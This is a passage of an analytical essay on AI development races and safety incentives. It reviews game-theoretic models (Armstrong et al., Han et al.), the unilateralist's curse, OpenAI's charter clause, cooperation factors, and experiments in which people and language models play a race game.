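This is a good argument against treating any technology as inevitable, but a weaker one against Joy's remedy. Warnings and agreements are among the ways people react, and both may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Shoppers could also reject modified food after it reached the shops, but if something that copies itself escaped, people might have no chance to respond in time.

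Other critics thought that relinquishment was impossible or premature. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos asked how anyone could judge technologies in advance when people still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance. But Joy only had to judge whether a technology might cause an irreversible catastrophe, which can be easier than weighing all the harms and benefits of the car.

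### How reliable past warnings have been

People who warn about technology often hear that earlier alarms came to nothing. Jonas thought this was unfair because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*). He had a point, but it also makes past warnings hard to judge, because when nothing happens after a warning, either people prevented the harm or there was never any danger.

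The European Environment Agency, an EU body, examined past warnings in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs, overfishing and mad cow disease. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The editors also looked for false alarms, in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary. They found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, though they suggested the Y2K computer bug for later study.

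Critics saw this as a gap, and the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill it with a chapter called *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter examined 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and, as The Nature Institute reports, classed only four as genuine false alarms. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the US government vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, so false alarms can do harm. In many of the other cases, the risk turned out to be real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had acted on the warning.

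The count shows that critics of regulation had been careless with their examples, but not that only 4 or 5 percent of warnings are false. The 88 cases came from lists of complaints, not from a sample of all warnings, and the first volume had mostly selected cases in which the warnings proved right. The definition of a false alarm in regulation also leaves out baseless alarms that the government ignored and unsettled cases, some of which may turn out to be harmless. To find out how often warnings are right, someone would have to list them as people made them, before the outcomes were known, and then follow them all.

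Even an unreliable warning can be worth acting on. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the harm is above 2 percent. Rabi reasoned this way when he told Fermi that ten percent was not a remote possibility. But a company that pays the whole cost of the precaution and bears only a tenth of the harm gains from acting only if the chance is above 20 percent, so it may have no selfish reason to heed a warning it believes.

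## The first models of a race to build AI, 2013 to 2020

A company racing to be first has a further reason to ignore a warning, because precautions may make it lose the race as well as cost it money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) stated this worry as a formal claim about AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, released the paper that year, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

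### The race to the precipice

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

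A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 percent of the time and its AI works 80 percent of the time, so its expected payoff rises to 0.544.

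| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0.32, B gets 0.544 |
| A chooses 0.8 | A gets 0.544, B gets 0.32 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both teams are at 0.8, either can raise its payoff from 0.4 to 0.408 by cutting to 0.6 alone. The cuts stop when both teams reach 0.5, where each can expect a payoff of only 0.25 and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

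Neither team would have cut its safety straight to 0.5, because against a fully safe rival that would give it 0.4375, less than the 0.5 from staying fully safe. A choice between full safety and half safety is therefore a stag hunt, and the teams reach half safety only through a series of small cuts. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. A modest legal minimum can therefore help. If the law required safety of at least 0.8, both teams would stop there, and the risk would be 20 percent instead of 50.

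When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain per unit of safety cut, se/µ, equals the expected loss, 1/n.

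More teams make the race more dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. Each team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, and it has less reason to be careful. A larger µ lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by taking shortcuts.

Enmity (e) also has a large effect. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams return to full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a pledge could work like lower enmity, since losing is less bad if the winner shares the profits.

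The model's prediction therefore depends largely on how a company compares a rival's victory with a disaster. If it expects a disaster to kill everyone and a rival's victory to cost it only profits, its e is close to 0 and the model predicts no race. A dangerous race needs teams that think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, or teams that underestimate the risk. The model covers only the first kind of team, since every team in it knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is.

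### What rivals know about each other

The paper's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. The table shows the risk for two teams when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's chooses full safety here, because capability varies so much that a shortcut is unlikely to decide the race. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and chooses a safety level of 0.5 if its capability is 1 out of a possible 2. When both capabilities are public, the winner is less safe the closer the race is. If the leader has a capability of 1.6 and the runner-up 1.2, the runner-up can win by setting its safety level just over 0.4 below the leader's. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to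 0.4, where the runner-up could not win even by giving up all precautions.

However, adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take chances and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. When enmity and µ are both low, teams knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than teams knowing only their own.

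Knowing a rival's position may make a race worse, but companies that want to end a race need to know whether their rivals are slowing down. The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements, so it does not show that AI companies should keep their progress secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the 2013 model, warns that racing would encourage secrecy and prevent public debate about the risks. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

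### Meditations on Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought this kind of argument to a much larger audience with his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, stands for what is wrong with civilisation. Alexander asked, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He answered that nobody does so on purpose. People compete for something, one of them finds that he can get more of it by sacrificing something else he values, and the others must do the same or lose. They all end up in the same relative position as before, but worse off.

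He gave 14 examples, including arms races, cancer and government corruption. In one, parents take second jobs to outbid other families for houses near good schools. Once all the parents do this, they live in the same houses as before and have less time at home.

Not all of his examples are social dilemmas. He imagines a country where every citizen gives himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the others will kill anyone who refuses to do so or to join in the killing. If everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, so these citizens need a way to stop together. The parents, by contrast, would be tempted to take second jobs even after everyone had agreed not to.

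Alexander thought four things had restrained such competition: spare resources, physical limits, companies' and politicians' need to please people, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. A coffee grower, for example, has to treat workers well enough to keep them, unless robots can pick the coffee. He hoped people would build a superintelligence that shared human values and could end the competition for good, but that hope also gives people a reason to race to build it first.

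Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are completely selfish, when making them even 5 percent less selfish would change the outcome. The experiments with punishment support this to some extent, since most players paid to punish free riders even when they could not benefit. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend only on selfishness, because if competition is fierce enough, a kind factory owner goes bankrupt and a less kind one replaces him. Kindness helps more where companies can give something up and still survive.

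### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also do something harmful that most of its members oppose, even when none of them is competing or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action alone. They disagree only about whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, it still happens if just one of them mistakenly thinks it would do good.

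In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

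This isn't a social dilemma, because nobody gains at the others' expense. If Austin had wanted only what was best for Australia and had known what would happen, he would have left the rabbits in England. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose remedies for errors of judgement, starting with sharing evidence. People who cannot talk to each other can still ask what they should believe if everyone else has decided against acting, and require a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1.

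When everyone's consent is necessary, the curse works in the other direction, and one party that is too pessimistic can block something good, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. Acting alone does have a benefit in the model, because at least one of several people will very likely recognize a worthwhile action and take it. Whether the curse is a serious problem depends on how many of the actions people consider are harmful, and on whether people can undo those actions.

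AI companies could face both problems. Suppose five careful companies build equally dangerous models, and the one whose tests happen to miss the danger releases its model. If that company would have held back after seeing the others' results, the cause was the unilateralist's curse, and sharing test results would have prevented the release. If it would have gone ahead anyway to avoid losing customers, the companies need a way to change each other's incentives.

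### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

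In the 2013 model, this promise would help by removing a team from the race just as the race became close, and by committing OpenAI to treat a careful rival's success as nearly as good as its own. It could also encourage rivals to be careful, since OpenAI would help only a project that took safety seriously.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success, and a company that wanted to keep racing could honestly doubt both. No other company had to make the same promise. The charter also said OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence.

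OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, but the clause is still in force along with the rest of the charter, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the change. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the clause. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This prediction commits OpenAI to much less than the charter does. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work and its public policy.

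### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, attributed this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to pressures that make carelessness expensive in older industries: customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and regulators can keep a product off the market. They gave reasons why each pressure might be weaker for AI.

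Customers can punish a careless company only if they can tell that it is careless. Most people cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and even experts struggle to explain the decisions of a neural network. Customers could wait and see which systems fail, but that is a poor method when one failure could be catastrophic. The victim may also be someone other than the customer. When a court buys a biased program for predicting who will reoffend, defendants suffer from the bias.

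Liability law has a similar limit. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Courts also act after the harm, and some harms, such as people losing trust in what they read online, are hard to trace to one company. Regulators could act earlier, but they need to understand the technology, and a company may move to a country with looser rules.

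These arguments show that companies may take too little care, and they might do so even without competitors. Competition makes the problem worse by making speed more valuable. Askell and colleagues call the result a collective action problem if the companies would prefer to be safer. Their definition is looser than Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. It includes stag hunts, because each company only has to think that defecting is in its interest given what it expects the others to do.

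They also point out that some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, companies would all earn more if they kept prices high, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Antitrust law protects this kind of competition. An agreement on safety standards would have to leave companies free to compete on price and quality.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will cooperate. In the letters used for the prisoner's dilemma, it does better to cooperate if

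pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Companies let outsiders inspect their work |
| Shared upside | R is high | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | S is not too low | A careful company that finishes second can still sell its product |
| Low advantage | T is low | A company that cuts corners alone has to pay damages |
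| Shared downside | P is low | If everyone is careless, an accident turns the public against the whole industry |

In the payoff table from *Against racing to AGI*, a company gets 4 if it races while its rival cooperates (T), 3 if both cooperate (R), 2 if both race (P) and 0 if it cooperates while its rival races (S). It should therefore race however much it trusts its rival. If customers avoided the less safe product when a safer one was available, and T fell to 2, the better choice would depend on p, the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperation would be better if p were above two thirds. If a careful company that came second also earned 1 instead of 0, p would only need to be above one half.

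Companies can build trust by being more open. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This could reassure rivals and the public if the assessors can see what matters and publish what they find.

The fifth factor can backfire, because the game becomes chicken if P falls below S. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can reduce cooperation in such games, since a company confident that its rival will hold back has more reason to race.

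They also describe two industries' attempts to regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the institute and can impose penalties. This fits Ostrom's finding that lasting institutions watch their members and punish those who break the rules.

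### Small groups of researchers

By 2019, researchers had counted at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, nearly all of them voluntary. LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 researchers, divided into groups, to see when people would follow such principles. In the model, a researcher who follows the principles gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few in a group follow them, everyone in the group loses a fraction m with probability r.

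A researcher's choice affects the outcome only if the group is otherwise exactly one person short. Suppose c is 0.1, the expected loss rm is 0.5, half of the group must follow the norm, and each of the others is as likely to follow it as not. In a group of four, a researcher has a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive, so following the norm reduces their expected loss by 0.19, more than the 0.1 they give up. In a group of 20, the chance is only about 18 percent, and the reduction of 0.09 is less than they give up.

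The simulated researchers copy each other rather than make this calculation. When two meet, one may adopt the other's strategy, usually if the other is doing better. Sometimes defection takes over completely. In other cases cooperators and defectors can coexist, but the population may still spend most of its time with almost everyone defecting. Full cooperation is rare. Low costs, small groups and a high perceived risk all help cooperation, but a low cost alone is not enough.

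LaCroix and Mohseni recommended starting with individual laboratories or professional bodies, letting people choose whether to join, and asking for a few commitments that are easy to meet instead of a long list. They doubted that the worldwide recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, was then drafting would do much better than the earlier documents. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The recommendation is not binding, so they risked little by adopting it, and their votes are weak evidence of what AI developers will do.

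The advice about small groups suits problems such as biased data or careless publication, where a laboratory may suffer for its own failures. It suits catastrophic risks less well, because the model treats a group that follows the norm as safe whatever other groups do. In reality, a careful laboratory cannot protect itself from a disaster that another laboratory causes. Everyone is then in one large group, which is the hardest case. LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them. That may be true of a single warning, but people who discover the exaggeration may ignore the next one.

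### Does the winner take all, and does safety cost speed?

The early race models depend heavily on the assumption that being first is worth far more than being second. In the 2013 model, teams that don't mind losing have no reason to cut safety. Askell and colleagues admitted that the assumption may be false for AI. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, which often outweighs the advantage of being first. The race may also have no end, so that companies have to keep working to stay ahead.

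So far the evidence is against a single winner. Several companies have held the lead since 2022, and none has kept its rivals from catching up. But the assumption of a single winner was about a more powerful system than any they have built, such as Good's machine that designs its own successors. A company that expects to build such a system soon may race for it even if it is wrong about what the winner would gain.

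*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three reasons a company might hurry to develop AI: it wants the benefits sooner, it ignores harm that falls on others, or it wants to take the prize from a rival. The first two could still apply to a company with no competitors, so an agreement between rivals would not remove them.

The other assumption is that safety work slows development. *To regulate or not* (2019) also assumes this, although in its model only the unsafe developer suffers the disaster. The assumption isn't true of all safety work. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model 100 times larger trained without it. Safety researchers had helped develop this training method. A company has a commercial reason to do this kind of work however fast its rivals are moving.

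Testing a model for longer or delaying its release does take time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn of 2026 to work on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The assumption therefore seems to hold for the precautions that matter most in a race, those that require a company to wait.

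Speed can reduce safety even if no company cuts its safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by studying existing systems. If companies advance quickly, researchers have less time to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. A company that moves fast can shorten that time for everyone, even if it spends generously on safety.

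## When racing is a dilemma: an evolutionary model and its laboratory tests, 2019 to 2026

In the 2013 race model, the teams as a group always do best when they are all fully careful. The computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues dropped that assumption in *To regulate or not*. In their model, careless teams finish the technology sooner, and if the danger is small enough, all the teams are better off being careless. They wanted to know how large the danger has to be before a race becomes a dilemma. Han and other researchers have since had people, and then language models, play a version of the race as a game.

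### How the model works

Two teams race to complete W rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a prize B. In each round the teams also share income b, for example from early products, in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays c per round for precautions. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

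In one of the paper's examples, a safe team needs 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Two safe teams split the prize, so each gets 50 per round, plus 1 in income after paying for precautions. Two unsafe teams also split it but finish in two thirds of the time, so each gets 75 per round plus 2 in income, provided it avoids a setback. The table shows the average payoffs per round at four levels of risk if no regulator is watching.

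| Risk of a setback | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 76.2 | 51 | 38.5 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 45.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |

Han and his colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy others that do well rather than picking the best choice from a table like this. Their model has a population of 100 teams that race in pairs. Now and then, one team compares its average payoff with another's and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other team earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If β is 0.1, a team has a 50 percent chance of copying one that earns the same and a 73 percent chance of copying one that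 earns 10 more. Very occasionally, a team tries a strategy at random. Han and his colleagues calculated how much of the time the whole population ends up safe or unsafe.

In a large population, the strategy that spreads is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so safety spreads if R + S is greater than T + P. At a risk of 70 percent, R + S is 51.6 and T + P is 68.8, so unsafe development spreads, even though two safe teams would earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones. At 90 percent, T + P falls to 22.9 and safety spreads.

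The model also includes teams that play tit-for-tat, a strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments but does not help in a short race for a large prize. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round. When the tit-for-tat team retaliates, it only matches the rival's speed, so the rival stays ahead and takes the whole prize.

### The three regions

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, only the speed gain, s, and the risk, p, matter. Two unsafe teams get the prize s times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − p, so they gain by racing only if s(1 − p) is greater than 1. The test for which strategy spreads gives a second threshold from the same payoffs.

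Both teams do better if both are safe when p > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads through the population when p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, teams are better off being safe, and imitation makes them safe. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and the teams are better off for it. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, the same group (Han, Pereira and colleagues) concludes that only the middle region needs extra measures to make teams safe. A rule that forced two teams to be safe at a risk of 20 percent would cut each team's payoff from 61.6 to 51.

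The conclusion about the lowest region is correct for the teams, but the model leaves out everyone else's gains and losses. If setbacks also hurt the public, a race that suits both teams can still be bad for society. The public may also benefit from getting a useful technology sooner, so a race that is bad for both teams could be good for society.

The conclusion about the highest region is also weaker than it sounds, because in this example safety becomes a dominant strategy only when the risk exceeds about 99 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, a safe team facing an unsafe rival gets 0.6 per round and would get 7.7 by racing, so the teams are still in a stag hunt. Imitation and random experiments eventually move a population of 100 teams to safety, but a few companies that expect each other to race could go on racing. Even if penalties were unnecessary, these companies might need assurance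 that their rivals will choose safety.

The middle region is wide because the slightest lead wins the entire prize. Even if skipping precautions made a team only 10 percent faster, the region would run from 9 to 70 percent. It is wider still with more teams, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and beats all the others. For N teams, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With five teams and s at 1.5, safety spreads only if the risk is above 94 percent.

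These results depend on the winner taking everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of research, points out that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race. It argues that AI development need not become one if companies share safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits.

### Short and long races

In a race of a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, so teams care about their income from each round instead. If p is the risk, two safe teams each earn 1 per round and two unsafe teams each earn 2(1 − p), so both teams do better by racing when the risk is below 50 percent. But in the model, tit-for-tat teams replace unsafe ones once the risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, teams are therefore more careful than is good for them, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take risks.

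This reversed dilemma depends on an odd feature of the model's payoffs, in which the team that is behind suffers no setback. A tit-for-tat team that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe itself from the second round on but stays slightly behind, so it earns almost as much as its rival without the risk. In the paper's extension of the model, a setback wipes out both teams. The tit-for-tat teams then take over only above 50 percent, and the reversed dilemma disappears. The advice to promote risk-taking in long races therefore applies only if a careless company that comes second is safe from the consequences.

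The length of the race also changes what a regulator can do. In the model, a regulator may catch an unsafe team in any round, and the team then earns no income for that round. In the short race, the team loses at most 4 this way, while the prize is worth 100 per round, so neither threshold depends on the chance of getting caught. A regulator would have to slow the teams down or reduce the prize. In the long race, income is nearly all that teams have to lose, so frequent checks can make them act safely.

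Han and colleagues also added safe teams that punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, but slow themselves down in the process. If a punisher can bring its rival to a complete halt, safety prevails throughout the middle region, even though the punisher halts too. In the lowest region, however, punishment can hold back development that would have benefited both teams. They found that rewards avoid this problem. A safe team can speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff, so that being careful delays the other team less.

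The model can guide policy only if we know which region a race is in. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article in The Conversation by the model's creators, points out that there are hundreds of AI races, from digital marketing to weapons. A single rule for all of them would be too strict for some and too weak for others. The model shows how the need for regulation depends on the risk, but it does not estimate the risk. Nobody can measure p for a system that does not exist yet, and companies disagree about it.

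### Which game the experiment's players faced

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each running a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

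The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would take everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. A player who finished second faced no setback.

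If each player makes the same choice in all nine rounds, the expected payoffs are:

Both safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each

Both unsafe: (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p) each

Unsafe against safe: (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p)

Safe against unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

Mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual racing when the risk, p, is above about 13 percent. Racing against a safe rival becomes worse than playing safe when 121.6(1 − p) falls below 59, at a risk of about 51 percent. Racing against an unsafe rival becomes worse than playing safe when 68(1 − p) falls below 5.4, at about 92 percent. The paper reports the same three thresholds as 0.132, 0.515 and 0.921.

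| Maximum risk | Game | Risk levels in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock | 10% |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 51% to 92% | Stag hunt | 60% and 90% |
| Above 92% | None: safety is dominant | None |

None of the risk levels in the experiment made a prisoner's dilemma, at least for players who stick to one choice.

Players could change their choice every round, however, which again gave them a reason to be unsafe. Suppose a player's rival is always safe and the maximum risk is 90 percent. In a nine-round race, a player who is unsafe in only one round wins by half a step, with a 10 percent chance of a setback. This is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. In the 2013 model, too, teams that would never have halved their safety all at once had reason to make a small cut.

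The rule that only winners face a setback can also make losing better than winning when the risk is high. If one player always races and the other starts safe and then copies, the copier finishes half a step behind. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the winner's expected payoff is 11.8 and the loser's is 16.6. A real company that comes second to a reckless rival has no such protection if the rival's AI causes a disaster.

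### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent of those in the main analysis were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. The prize for winning the race was worth £2.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the rates of unsafe choices were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter, but these attitudes, measured beforehand by having participants choose between gambles, did not predict who would race.

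The first result is surprising because the two situations, though both stag hunts, are very different. At 60 percent, a player choosing between always playing safe and always playing unsafe should choose safety only if at least 68 percent confident that the rival will play safe. At 90 percent, 3 percent confidence is enough. If people had weighed the payoffs at all carefully, far fewer would have raced at 90 percent.

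People raced more when the maximum risk was 10 percent, in 64.0 percent of choices, and the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant. Players also chose safety more than a third of the time in a game where both would have earned more by racing.

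The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Alchian's opponent at RAND in 1950 had also usually answered a defection with one of his own. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were also somewhat more likely to make one later.

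The paper's title refers to another finding, that players who fell behind raced more. The evidence for this is weak. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result just reached significance at the usual 5 percent level when the analysis took first-round choices into account (p = 0.048), but not when it left them out (p = 0.113). Simpler versions of the analysis gave estimates in the opposite direction, which were also not significant. The researchers had not predicted the effect, and analyzing the data in several ways made it more likely that one analysis would show an effect by chance.

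The experiment also cannot show that competition made people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Some may have chosen unsafe development because it paid more in every round, or because they liked the gamble. Comparing the participants with people who played alone, or whose pay did not depend on beating anyone, would help separate these motives.

The evolutionary model did not predict people's behavior well either. With strong imitation of successful strategies, it predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to reduce β, the strength of imitation, to 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more, so the model treats most of people's behavior as noise. It may still describe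 how an industry changes over many years, but it is little help in predicting what a few players will do in nine rounds.

### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They paired each model with a copy of itself. The table compares five of the models with people. The human figures leave out the first round.

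| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, which people hardly did. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22 and 33 percent of the time. Opus 5 raced on nearly every move in the deadlock, where the risk was 10 percent, and almost never in the stag hunt with a 90 percent risk. Its overall rate implies that it hardly ever raced in the other stag hunt, at 60 percent, either. This pattern gives both players their best outcome if each has to make the same choice in every round. It was easier for Opus 5 to achieve because it played against a copy of itself,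 so its rival always had the same policy.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into 11 common patterns of moves and positions. People showed all 11, while every Opus 5 player showed one of the same two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, but GPT-5.4 nano hardly reacted to it, though it raced about as often as people did. A company or government that used language models to rehearse a race could correctly predict how often rivals race on average and still misjudge how they would respond to each other.

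It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. In another test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q. Presenting the game through different stories changed the play when P meant safe, but not when Q did, although the game was the same.

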